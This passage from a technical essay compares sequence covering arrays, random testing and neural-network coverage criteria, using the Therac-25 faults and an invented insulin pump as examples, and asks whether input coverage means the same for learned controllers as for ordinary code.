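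The fault occurred during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set the magnets that steer its beam. Leveson and Turner explain that the program checked for edits only on its first pass through a delay routine and missed any made during later passes. If the operator corrected the mode and returned to the command line within those eight seconds, the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays, but a separate part of the program registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine then fired with these mismatched settings.

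Kuhn and colleagues model this failure by describing each console interaction with four yes/no values: whether enough time has passed since the last interaction, whether X-rays are selected, whether electrons are selected, and whether the operator turns on the beam. The trigger is 1100 followed immediately by 0011, which means the operator selects X-rays after a pause, then hurriedly selects electrons and turns on the beam.

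They conclude that an adjacent cover would have guaranteed this test, but that is true only if the cover is strong enough. The trigger specifies all four values at both steps, while a two-way cover guarantees only two values at each. Such a cover might select X-rays after a pause and follow this with electrons and the beam on, yet leave plenty of time between the two steps. Three-way coverage would be enough, because the model never allows X-rays and electrons together. If X-rays are on, fixing the other two values therefore determines all four. An array of this strength needs ten rows, and the de Bruijn construction turns them into a series of 101 steps, which is a manageable amount of testing for a safety-critical machine.

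Choosing the parameters would have been harder. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the model knowing the flaw, but argue that testers of such a dangerous machine could reasonably have included the time delay. That seems doubtful, since AECL's engineers didn't try typing faster even when they knew a patient had been burned. A tester who thought of timing would also have needed a "fast" setting of under eight seconds. If "fast" had meant ten seconds and "slow" a minute, the suite would have reached full coverage and still missed the fault.

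The trigger for a later accident at Yakima, Washington, depended on timing, so no list of action orders could have captured it. While the machine waited for other events, its program ran a loop that added one to a counter on each pass and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold no number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner report that the operator pressed "set" just as the counter reached zero, and the machine fired at full energy with the turntable in the wrong place. She had performed her actions in the normal order. If each press falls on a random pass, a tester would have to repeat that sequence about 770 times for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

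### Time between events as a parameter

Testers can include timing by treating the gap between two events as a parameter and dividing it into bands. For the pump, the bands might be less than one hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Any three events have six possible orders and two gaps, which gives 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 timed orders. Each run contains only one of these for a given three events, so a three-way suite needs at least 54 tests instead of six. The eight-test suite in the previous section is far too small. It also has no gap of more than four hours, because its events are half an hour apart and the first and last are separated by two and a half hours.

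Choosing good bands requires knowledge of the system. According to a 2019 tutorial by SBA Research, covering all t-way combinations gives strong assurance when no fault needs more than t variables to trigger it. The tutorial's exceptions include timing and the division of values into groups that the tester treats as equivalent. Both apply to a timing parameter divided into bands. Knowing how long an insulin dose acts can help a tester choose the bands, but AECL's engineers had no comparable reason to look at eight seconds.

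Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chek Pin Yang and co-authors on how the time between events affects sequence testing of a real-time system. In *Real-Time Sequence Testing of an Automotive Electric Machine Control Systems* (2018), the same team (Dhadyalla, Yang and colleagues) tested a safety monitor in a prototype electric motor controller. They ran 2,688 tests of three-event sequences in real time, and 210 of them triggered a fault. They tested the running system because such systems must respond within milliseconds, and model-based methods usually simplify away timing. The result shows that sequence tests can find faults in a real controller at full speed, but it is weaker evidence about rare faults, because about one test in thirteen triggered this one.

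### Letting the tester decide which orders matter

The criteria so far treat every order as equally important. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the tester choose what to cover. The tester lists sets of possible test sequences, each containing sequences they consider equivalent, and a suite covers a set if it includes at least one sequence from it. Coverage is the number of sets covered divided by the number that the system's rules make possible.

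The earlier criteria fit this scheme. "A at some point before B" describes one set of sequences, and "A immediately before B" describes a smaller one. The tester can also list more specific concerns, such as every pairing of a withdrawal from one bank account with a deposit into another, because an interruption between the two could lose money. If the list is too long to test, the tester can group items and accept one test per group.

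Merging sequences is safe only if the system treats them alike. Elyasaf and colleagues give the example of noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but only 26,830 if games that are rotations or reflections of one another count as the same. A program that mishandles only one corner of the board does not treat these games alike, and a tester who tried only a different corner would miss the mistake.

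They compared two criteria on faults they planted in a simple communication protocol and on one fault in Moodle, a web application for running courses. For each criterion, a search program picked ten of 50,000 valid tests to cover as many of its items as possible. The table shows how often those ten tests caught each fault, compared with ten tests picked at random.

| Events that trigger the fault | Random | Events in order, gaps allowed | Events back to back |
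|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol: sender receives two acknowledgements | 22% | 20% | 71% |
| Protocol: receiver sends a rejection, then an acknowledgement | 73% | 64% | 99% |
| Protocol: sender receives two rejections, then receiver sends an acknowledgement | 7% | 9% | 22% |
| Protocol: sender sends twice, then receives an acknowledgement | 82% | 81% | 98% |
| Moodle: teacher adds a question, student submits an exam, teacher submits the question | 37% | 99% | 51% |

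The back-to-back criterion did best on all four protocol faults, as expected, since Elyasaf and colleagues had planted faults triggered by consecutive events. The looser criterion did no better than chance on most of them. For pairs, one likely reason is that its list was too easy to complete. The protocol has eleven events, which form 121 ordered pairs, and suites of every size they compared reached the same score, so the search had no basis for choosing between them. The looser criterion was far better in Moodle, where other actions could come between the important ones. Elyasaf and colleagues therefore don't claim that either criterion is better in general.

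A tester of the invented pump could use this freedom to include timing without a separate parameter. She would add "half an hour passes" to the list of events, then require a manual dose, a set change and a dropout in that order, with no more than eight half-hours between the dose and the dropout. Other events may occur in between, and any of them may repeat. One such run would expose the pump's failure, but she could write the item only if she already suspected that a set change soon after a dose is dangerous.

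## How much better are order-covering suites than random testing?

A tester can also find the invented pump's failure without a covering suite, by shuffling the six events before each run. On average, one shuffled run in six puts the manual dose, the set change and the dropout in the order that causes the failure, so a few runs will probably expose it. A covering suite is worth building only if it does clearly better than shuffling. When events can come in any order, its advantage is modest and can be calculated with simple probability.

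### What random orders cover by chance

Majumdar and Niksic (2018), in *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?*, prove a general result about how much a set of random tests will cover. Suppose a tester has a list of m goals, such as the 120 three-event orders of the pump's events, and one random test meets any given goal with probability at least p. The proof has three steps:

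1. A single test misses a given goal with probability at most 1 − p, so N independent tests all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. The probability that the N tests miss at least one goal is no greater than the sum over all m goals, which is m × (1 − p)ᴺ.
3. This falls below any chosen risk ε once N reaches (ln m + ln 1/ε) / p, where ln is the natural logarithm.

That many random tests therefore meet every goal with probability at least 1 − ε. The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so a thousand times as many goals require only about 7/p more tests.

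For orders of t events, p is 1/t!, the share of all possible tests that contain a given order. With six events, t = 3 and a 1% risk of missing at least one order, the formula gives 57 random tests, and solving step 2 exactly reduces this to 52. Kuhn and colleagues' covering suite is guaranteed to cover every order in ten tests. At three hours a run on a real pump, the suite takes 30 hours instead of 156.

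The difference is smaller for a tester who only wants to find one failure. Ten random tests have a 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%, chance of including the pump's fatal order. If the trigger had four events, 38 random tests would have an 80% chance of including it, while the 38-test suite would always include it. A tester who wants a 99% chance of covering all 360 four-event orders needs 247 random tests.

Random testing has at least a 63% chance of finding any given t-event trigger if it uses as many shuffled runs as a covering suite of strength t has tests. Such a suite needs at least t! tests, and t! random orders miss the trigger with probability (1 − 1/t!)^(t!), which is always below 37%. The chance of finding the trigger is higher for longer lists of events, as the table shows for the smaller suites from later work.

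| Events | Strength | Tests in the covering suite | Chance that as many random tests include a given trigger | Random tests that cover everything with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 77% | 52 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 81% | 62 |
| 80 | 3 | 17 | 95% | 98 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 64% | 247 |
| 10 | 4 | 51 | 89% | 309 |
| 80 | 4 | 168 | 99.9% | 519 |

The chance rises because a longer list needs a larger covering suite, while the probability that one shuffled run contains a given trigger stays the same.

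A tester can also measure the coverage of random runs afterwards. Ten shuffled runs leave about 19 of the pump's 120 three-event orders untested on average, and twenty leave about three. She can then list the missing orders and add a few runs that contain them, which gives the same guarantee as a designed suite.

All these figures depend on shuffling the events evenly. Ten ordinary days drawn from the operational profile would have less than a 1% chance of including the pump's trigger. A covering suite does far better than that kind of random testing, but mostly because it ignores how often each order occurs in use, which shuffling does too.

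Triggers made of consecutive events are harder to hit by chance. If the pump's six events can repeat, there are 216 possible runs of three consecutive events, and a de Bruijn sequence fits all of them into 218 steps. Under Majumdar and Niksic's bound, 2,988 random steps are enough to contain any one given run with 99% probability. The bound is conservative because the proof divides the random series into separate blocks of three and doesn't count runs that cross from one block to the next. About 1,000 random steps would probably be enough, which is still nearly five times the length of the de Bruijn sequence.

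### When the trigger is longer than expected

A covering suite is not guaranteed to include triggers longer than its strength. The pump's ten-test suite leaves out at least 210 of the 360 four-event orders, and rerunning it will never reveal a failure that needs one of those orders. Ten newly generated random orders have a 35% chance of including any particular four-event trigger.

In *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2012) studied failures that depend on combinations of features in configurable software. They point out that even a small random suite has some minimum chance of detecting such a failure, however many features it involves, and they count this as an advantage of random testing.

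For free orders, the tester can also get this benefit from a covering suite by randomly reassigning the six events to the suite's six letters before each round of testing. The suite still covers every three-event order, because the guarantee doesn't depend on which event has which letter. Every four-event trigger now has the same chance of appearing, equal to the share of four-event orders the suite contains. For the ten-test suite, that chance could be as high as 42%. The reassignment adds no tests to a round, and a second round with new letters can catch failures that the first missed.

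### Bug depth and hitting families

Researchers who test concurrent software, where the steps of several tasks can interleave in many ways, have studied the same problem under different names. Chistikov, Majumdar and Niksic (2016), in *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs*, define the depth of a bug as the smallest number of events that must occur in a particular order to expose it. If a program fails whenever one task reads a value before another has written it, the bug has depth two. A depth-three bug might need one event to establish a condition, another to break it and a third to rely on it. The pump's failure fits this pattern because the manual dose makes the insulin record matter, the set change makes it wrong, and the dropout makes the network depend on it.

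A schedule is a complete order of events, and a set of schedules is a d-hitting family if it contains every possible order of any d events. When all orders are possible, a d-hitting family is the same as a sequence covering array of strength d. The two differ when some events have prerequisites, because a hitting family must include only the orders that can happen.

Chistikov and colleagues found small families of schedules for events that form a tree, where each event has at most one direct prerequisite. For instance, opening a file might allow several reads, and each read might allow further steps. Two schedules cover every pair of events, however large the tree. One works through the branches from left to right, finishing each branch before starting the next, and the other works from right to left. The two tests that covered all pairs on the Air Force laptop follow this pattern. The number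 of schedules needed to cover all triples of events in a balanced tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of events.

### When some orders are hard to reach by chance

Prerequisites can make random testing much worse. Suppose the pump has a start-up routine of 19 steps in a fixed order, and the sensor can drop out before the routine, between any two steps, or after it. This gives 20 possible schedules. If the pump fails only when the dropout comes before the first step, one of the 20 exposes the failure, and a tester who picks schedules evenly at random needs 90 runs for a 99% chance of finding it. Two designed runs, one with the dropout first and one with it last, cover every possible pair.

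Majumdar and Niksic use a routine of this shape to show the limits of their theorem. For a routine with n fixed steps, the theorem calls for about 2n × ln n random tests to cover the pairs, while the designed suite needs only two tests, whatever the value of n.

For three-event orders, the designed suite loses most of this advantage. Only one schedule has the dropout between steps 7 and 8, and the same is true of every other gap, so Chistikov and colleagues conclude that the suite has to include all 20 schedules. When one event can interrupt a long fixed routine anywhere, any three-way suite must therefore grow linearly with the routine's length. Random testing would take 149 runs to cover all 20 schedules with 99% probability, mostly because it repeats schedules it has already tried.

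How a tester draws the random schedules also matters. The easiest method is to build each schedule one event at a time, tossing a coin to choose between the dropout and the next start-up step. The dropout then comes last only if 19 tosses in a row select the start-up routine, which has a 1 in 524,288 chance of happening. Majumdar and Niksic warn that choosing events this way can be exponentially worse than using a more careful method.

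Probabilistic Concurrency Testing (PCT) is a scheduler that gives every task a random priority and always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. In the start-up example, this puts the dropout first in half the runs and last in the other half. To reach orders where the dropout falls in the middle, PCT also lowers a task's priority at d − 1 randomly chosen moments, where d is the depth of the bugs it is looking for. For a program with k tasks and n steps in total, each run is guaranteed at least a 1/(k × nᵈ⁻¹) chance of exposing any given bug of depth d.

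PCT needs to know the tasks in advance, but in many systems new events appear only as the program runs, because one message causes another. Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, describe a system in which one component records transactions and another shuts the system down. If the shutdown message overtakes the record message, the recording component tries to use a file it has already closed and crashes. Their scheduler adds each new event to a chain of events that must happen in order, and it gives the chains priorities, as PCT does with tasks. Its guaranteed chance is 1/(w² × nᵈ⁻¹), where w is the largest number of events that could happen at the same time.

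This guarantee is useful for systems with many prerequisites, but not when events can occur in any order. For a pair of events in the 20-event start-up example, the guaranteed chance is 1 in 80, compared with 1 in 524,288 from coin tosses. For three of the pump's six free events, it is 1 in 1,296, while plain shuffling gives 1 in 6.

Arcuri and Briand reach similar conclusions for combinations of settings. Without constraints, random testing becomes more effective as the number of features grows, until it almost equals combinatorial testing. This is because covering all pairs takes more tests as settings are added, and the same number of random tests is then more likely to include any given pair of values. If the settings are on–off, each random test has a one in four chance of including a given pair. Five tests can cover all pairs of four settings, and five random tests include a given pair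 76% of the time. For ten settings, six tests can cover all pairs, and six random tests include a given pair 82% of the time. For 126 settings, the figures are ten tests and 94%.

With constraints, however, they show that random testing can be arbitrarily worse. Suppose a device has a special mode that works only if ten other on–off settings are all on. The ten settings have 1,024 valid combinations with the mode off and one with it on. A tester who picks uniformly at random from these 1,025 configurations would need about 3,070 tests for a 95% chance of trying the mode, and each additional required setting roughly doubles that number. Any covering suite would include a test with the mode on, because it must cover both values of every setting.

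### When a designed test costs more

A designed suite can also lose its advantage if each of its tests takes longer to produce. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculate how much longer each test can take before this happens. They divide a program's possible inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any error. An ideal systematic method tests each group exactly once. Random testing samples inputs uniformly, so it may test some groups several times and others never. Both methods aim for a degree of confidence x, meaning that a share x of all inputs belongs to groups already tested.

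If a random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units, random testing is expected to reach confidence x sooner whenever c is greater than

1 / (e × x × (1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718.

For 90% confidence, this limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic method must take less than 41 milliseconds per test. The limit rises with the required confidence, reaching about 37 at 99%, because random testing spends more and more of its time on groups it has already tried.

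The limit favors systematic testing because it assumes the locations of the groups are known, which they never are in practice. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, the systematic method usually had to be considerably faster than the limit suggests, but it could be much slower when a few huge groups contained most of the inputs and a great many tiny groups contained the rest. Failures with rare triggers could well produce tiny groups like these.

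For the pump, the time needed to design the tests hardly matters. A program can build the ten-test suite once, testers can reuse it for every new version of the controller, and each run on real hardware takes three hours however its order was chosen. Design time matters more if the simulator finishes a run in milliseconds or the suite has to satisfy complicated restrictions. A tester could then use Böhme and Paul's hybrid method, which starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when they are predicted to find more per unit of time. The hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both.

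### Choosing random tests that differ

Adaptive random testing is a compromise between drawing tests blindly and working through a list. It picks each new test to be unlike the earlier ones, on the theory that failing inputs tend to lie close together. If one input passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the tester learns more by trying something distant. A common version works as follows:

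1. Run one random test.
2. Draw several random candidates for the next test.
3. Measure how far each candidate is from the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate with the greatest distance, then return to step 2.

The tester has to define the distance between two tests. For the pump, she might count how many of the 15 pairs of events the two tests run in opposite orders. By this measure, the test farthest from any given test is its reverse. Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm also adds the reverse of each test it chooses.

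Distance is less helpful after that. Any third order that reverses d pairs of the first test reverses the other 15 − d pairs of the second, so it can't be more than seven pairs away from both. Many orders reach that distance, and the tester can't tell from distance alone which of them contain the three-event orders still missing. Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm also draws random candidates, but it scores them by the number of uncovered orders they contain, which is a more direct measure if the tester knows that failures depend on order. Adaptive random testing suits testers who expect failures to cluster but don't know what kind of combination causes them.

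### Experiments on ordinary programs

Most experiments comparing these methods tested combinations of settings or input values in ordinary programs, not input sequences in learned controllers. They still show whether the mathematically predicted advantage appears with real faults.

Wu, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing*, compared the three methods on nine real programs. Their 1,683 scenarios varied the failure rate and how much the tester knew about the program's parameters and constraints. Combinatorial testing matched or beat the other methods in 98% of the scenarios. This makes it a safe choice, but the figure doesn't show how often it was better.

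The methods differed significantly when faults were hard to detect, meaning the failure rate was relatively low. This makes sense because a few random tests usually find an easy fault.

A covering suite isn't guaranteed to find every rare failure, however, because some have very long triggers. A failure that needs three particular on–off values occurs in one random test in eight. Without constraints, a failure would occur in fewer than one random test in 10,000 only if it depended on at least fourteen on–off settings, or on at least five settings with ten values each. A covering suite of ordinary strength isn't guaranteed to cover triggers that long. The pump's failure is different because it is rare in use but common among shuffled orders.

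Combinatorial testing had less of an advantage when the tester didn't know the program's constraints. If there were many unknown constraints, a large random suite did about as well. This is probably because the program rejects some of the designed tests, and since a covering suite repeats few combinations, some of those in the rejected tests go untested. The Air Force team's suite also included invalid tests, but the testers knew the rule and could repair them.

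Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) compared combinatorial and random testing to resolve conflicting results from earlier studies. They used the Siemens suite, a standard collection of small programs with known faulty versions, and measured how much of the code the tests ran and how many faults they found. Combinatorial testing did as well as random testing or better in most cases, but the differences were small.

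*Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (Nie et al., 2015) found that when a failure needed a combination of exactly as many parameter values as the suite was designed to cover, combinatorial testing was ahead by only 10% to 30%. This is close to what probability predicts for pairs of on–off settings, where six random rows have an 82% chance of containing a given pair and a six-row covering array is certain to contain it. The difference was much smaller when the failure needed fewer values, because random tests then also hit the trigger easily. When the failure needed more values, combinatorial testing was not necessarily better. Adaptive random testing greatly improved on plain random testing but remained behind combinatorial testing.

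A tester rarely knows the size of the trigger in advance, so it would help if coverage itself predicted how many faults a suite will find. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculated more than ten measures for 295,624 test suites from eight open-source projects, without running the programs, and checked how well each measure tracked fault detection. The share of value combinations that a suite contains was a valid predictor. Measures of how evenly the tests are spread generally took less computation, and the properties of a suite could strongly affect how well any measure worked. The coverage result supports measuring the coverage of random suites too, because a tester can use the same measure to compare suites however she produced them. However, the study concerns combinations of values within one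 test, and its results might not hold for the order of events in a test.

### Experiments on sequences

Distributed databases provide some evidence about how well random testing finds faults that depend on the order of events. These databases keep copies of data on several machines, and they can fail when a network fault separates the machines at the wrong moment. Jepsen, a testing framework developed by Kyle Kingsbury, runs random operations on a database while randomly splitting and repairing the network. Majumdar and Niksic report that Jepsen has found faults in many widely used systems, usually within seconds once the test is set up.

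They explain this success with the same probability argument. One example is a fault in etcd, a database that stores small amounts of critical data. Five machines share the data, and one acts as leader. The network splits and leaves the leader in the smaller group. A user then writes a new value to the larger group, which elects another leader, and someone else reads the old value from the smaller group. In their simplified model, a random test produces these events in the right order with probability 4/375, or about once in 94 tests. About 302 tests are enough to cover the fault for all five possible leaders with 80% probability. The original test records contained hundreds or thousands of events, but only a few mattered.

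This evidence is biased, however. Majumdar and Niksic developed their explanation from faults that random testing had already found, and such a collection would rarely include faults that need a long or unusual sequence. Their work explains why Jepsen finds the faults it does, but it can't show how many it misses.

Kulahcioglu Ozkan and colleagues compared two ways of randomizing the order of events in tests of real distributed systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Their priority-based scheduler was usually better at finding bugs than simple random exploration. This supports the warning about choosing each step at random, but neither method was a fixed covering suite.

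The most direct comparison for sequences is Elyasaf and colleagues' experiment on a communication protocol and Moodle, which used suites of ten chosen tests. Based on the detection rates, and assuming random tests are independent, it would take about 100 random tests to match the best suite on the Moodle fault. It would take about 50 to match the back-to-back criterion on the protocol fault in which the sender receives two acknowledgements.

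These gains are larger than would be possible for the pump, whose events can occur in any order. Events in the protocol and in Moodle can repeat, and both systems restrict which event can come next, so some sequences are much harder to reach by chance than others. The gains also depended on the criterion, since the one that allowed gaps did no better than random testing on most of the protocol faults.

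## Does input coverage mean the same for a neural network as for ordinary code?

A tester who stops at three-way coverage assumes that few failures need four or more events or values. Good evidence supports this assumption for ordinary software, but that evidence may not extend to neural networks, which combine their inputs differently.

### Why testers expect short triggers

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They examined 329 error reports from a data system that NASA was developing and compared them with earlier reviews of other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the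 most complex failure needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions. No failure in any of these reviews needed more than six conditions.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, but acknowledges that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

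The structure of ordinary code probably explains much of the pattern. A program decides what to do at branches such as "if the reading is missing and the pump is running", and most branches check only a few conditions. SBA Research notes that the counts for failures resemble the number of conditions in each of 7,685 expressions from aircraft software. A neural network has no such branches, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

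The evidence has gaps even for ordinary software. The medical database held 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, but only 109 gave enough detail to count the conditions involved in the failure. If complicated failures are harder to describe, the other 233 may well include more of them. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) suggest in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* that "Mandelbugs", which are hard to reproduce, take more factors to trigger than other bugs, and that some of these factors act only indirectly. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their claim to software whose inputs take a few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, and most learned controllers meet neither requirement.

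NIST's *Autonomous Systems* nevertheless applies the rule to self-driving cars. It recommends covering all five-way to seven-way combinations, and cites a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. But the number of factors depends on how one describes the scene. A person can describe it with four facts, while a network that reads a camera image receives it as thousands of pixel values.

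### How many factors do learned systems need?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for failures of learned controllers. The most encouraging evidence is a simulated-driving experiment by Klück and colleagues (2023), cited by NIST, in which a three-way test suite found every type of fault on their list. Random testing and guided search did not always do so. The result doesn't prove that three factors were enough to trigger every fault, because a three-way suite also contains many larger combinations, and some of these can trigger faults by chance.

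Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (*TestifAI*, 2026) asked whether tests with one or two disturbances can predict the results with three or four. They disturbed the inputs of five networks, for example by blurring, brightening or zooming an image. Three disturbances at six levels each, including "none", give 216 settings. They ran the 91 settings with at most two disturbances, trained a second model on the results, and used it to predict the other 125. The predictions had an overall error below 7%. Where all three disturbances were strong, the largest error was about 11 percentage points.

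This supports low-strength testing, but only for a network's average accuracy. A network that reads 90% of blurred road signs correctly might still misread one kind of sign every time, which the average would not show. Arif and colleagues also tested networks on single images and sentences, where one mistake could not affect later inputs.

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network, points the other way. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how strongly two inputs i and j affect each other's contribution to the output, given a set S of other inputs:

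v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Here v is the network's output when it receives only the inputs in the set, with average values in place of the rest. The result is zero if i and j contribute independently. The number of inputs in S is the order of the interaction, so a high order means the pair's effect depends on many other inputs. In image networks, adversarial changes acted mainly through high-order interactions and hardly affected low-order ones. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, by some of the same researchers, reports the same pattern.

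This finding shows that a network can fail because of many small influences acting together. It doesn't show how often a controller will fail this way, because an attacker can alter every pixel at once, which would rarely happen in ordinary use.

### A covered band is not a tested region

Coverage also means less when testers have to divide continuous inputs into bands. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) extends coverage to a model's outputs, which also have to be divided into bands. For example, a test suite might have to include a case in every glucose band where the controller outputs a large insulin dose.

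Bands work if the system treats all values in a band alike. In ordinary code, a tester can often check this. If a line of the program suspends insulin below 70 mg/dL, she puts the edge of a band at 70. A network has no such line, and the points where its behaviour changes depend on all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Suppose a network fails only when three readings each fall in a particular tenth of their band. A random test within that combination of bands then has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, chance of triggering the failure. The tester will almost certainly see a pass and mark the combination as covered.

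Narrower bands help, but the number of tests needed rises quickly. Three-way coverage with v bands per reading needs at least v³ tests, so going from three bands to thirty raises the minimum from 27 tests to 27,000. Kuhn and colleagues call testing with bands "pseudoexhaustive" for this reason.

### Twelve high readings out of fifteen

Some failures occur only when many inputs combine, even if each input has just two possible values. For example, a network might receive the last 15 glucose readings, each marked only as high or not high, and order a dangerously large dose whenever at least 12 of them are high. Networks can easily learn to count like this because each neuron responds to a weighted sum of many inputs.

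No six readings can cause this failure on their own, since the other nine might all be low. The smallest combination that can cause it has 12 readings. For any six readings, a six-way suite must include a test where all six are high, but that test doesn't need to have six more high readings.

A test suite can reach full six-way coverage without triggering the failure, which needs at least 12 high readings in a window of 15. One such suite consists of all 32,192 windows with at most 11 high readings. It contains every six-way combination, because any six readings can take the required values while the other nine stay low. The same argument works for every strength up to eleven. Only twelve-way coverage guarantees finding the failure, and that takes at least 2¹² = 4,096 tests.

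Random testing finds it much sooner. If each reading is equally likely to be high or low, the share of windows that fail is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768, or about 1.8%,

where the four numbers count the windows with exactly 12, 13, 14 and 15 high readings. A tester needs 260 random windows for a 99% chance of seeing the failure. A six-way suite might also include it by luck. Such a suite has at least 64 tests, and 64 random windows would have a 68% chance.

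The 1.8% depends on the distribution of readings. If each reading were high only a fifth of the time, independently of the others, about one window in a million would fail. But glucose tends to stay high for a while after it rises, so a large meal might be enough to cause the failure.

Ordinary programs can count too, and a counter caused the Therac-25 accident at Yakima. But an engineer can find a counter by reading the code and then test around its limit. If the tester of this network knew that the total mattered, she could make "number of high readings" a parameter with bands of 0–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, and four tests would expose the failure.

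The closed loop can also spread a failure over many steps. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes simulated crashes of Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car began to oscillate, and the swings could grow until it drifted out of its lane and hit a wall or a pole. It would be hard to trace such a crash to a few readings.

Testers have to run the whole suite again after a network is retrained, because retraining can change every weight. A bug fix in ordinary code changes particular lines, and testers can often work out which old results still hold. If retraining lowered the threshold in the example from 12 high readings to 11, another 1,365 windows would fail, and any earlier passes on those windows would no longer hold.

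### Counting what happens inside the network

Another approach measures how much of the network the tests use. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. In the most common kind of network, a neuron outputs the weighted total of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the simplest threshold is zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run.

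Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network, since the network usually runs the same few lines of code for every input. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the test inputs activate, varies far more. The 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

Tests can reach full neuron coverage without triggering a network's dangerous behavior. Suppose three neurons each count the high readings in a different group of five of the 15 readings, and the network orders the dangerous dose when the counts total at least 12. One test with a single high reading in each group activates all three neurons. Neuron coverage is then 100%, but the total is only three, so the network doesn't order the dangerous dose.

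Later criteria, such as k-multisection coverage, are more demanding. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that this criterion divides the range of values each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. In the small network, each neuron's total runs from 0 to 5. If k is six, six tests can reach every section for every neuron, with the first and third neurons' totals rising from 0 to 5 across the tests while the second's falls from 5 to 0. The combined total never exceeds 10, so no test fails.

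*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes several related measures and provides a tool that calculates them. Neuron boundary coverage counts how often tests push neurons above or below their training range, and strong activation coverage counts only the cases above it. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) measures coverage of combinations of neurons in a layer, because neuron coverage ignores their joint effects.

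The most elaborate criteria adapt modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule for life-critical aircraft software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "stop insulin if glucose is low or the signal is lost", three tests are enough: neither condition true, only the first true, and only the second true. According to NIST, meeting this criterion typically takes 85% to 90% or more of a software development budget.

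The neural-network version of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) replaces conditions and decisions with neurons in neighbouring layers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one form, sign–sign coverage, which counts the pairs of neurons where a change in the first neuron's sign independently changes the sign of the second. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons give a million pairs to test.

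| Criterion | What it counts | Full coverage of the small network without a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons that a test activates | Yes, with one test |
| k-multisection | Sections of each neuron's range that tests reach | Yes, with six tests |
| Pairs within a layer | On–off combinations of every two neurons | Yes, with four tests |
| Sign–sign | Pairs where one neuron switches another | No, if the output counts as a neuron |

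Sign–sign coverage finds the failure in this example because it requires a test that switches the output on, which is itself the failure. That is an advantage in a three-neuron network, but in a large one nobody knows in advance which of a million neuron pairs matters, and a dangerous action may differ from a safe one only in size.

### Counting states and transitions

These criteria look at one input at a time, so they miss what a recurrent network carries from step to step. DeepStellar, a method from 2019, covers the network's hidden state:

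1. Run the training data through the network and record the hidden state after every step.
2. Compress each hidden state to a few numbers and divide the space of possible values into a grid.
3. Treat each occupied cell as one abstract state, and record which cells follow which.
4. Measure how many of these states and transitions the tests reproduce.

testRNN, another method from 2019, looks at how much the hidden values change at each step and what patterns they form over several steps.

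Transition coverage accounts for order, but only from one step to the next. One test might move the memory from cell A to cell B and another from B to C, which covers both transitions without testing A, B and C in a row. A grid of 100 cells has up to 10,000 transitions and up to a million sequences of three cells.

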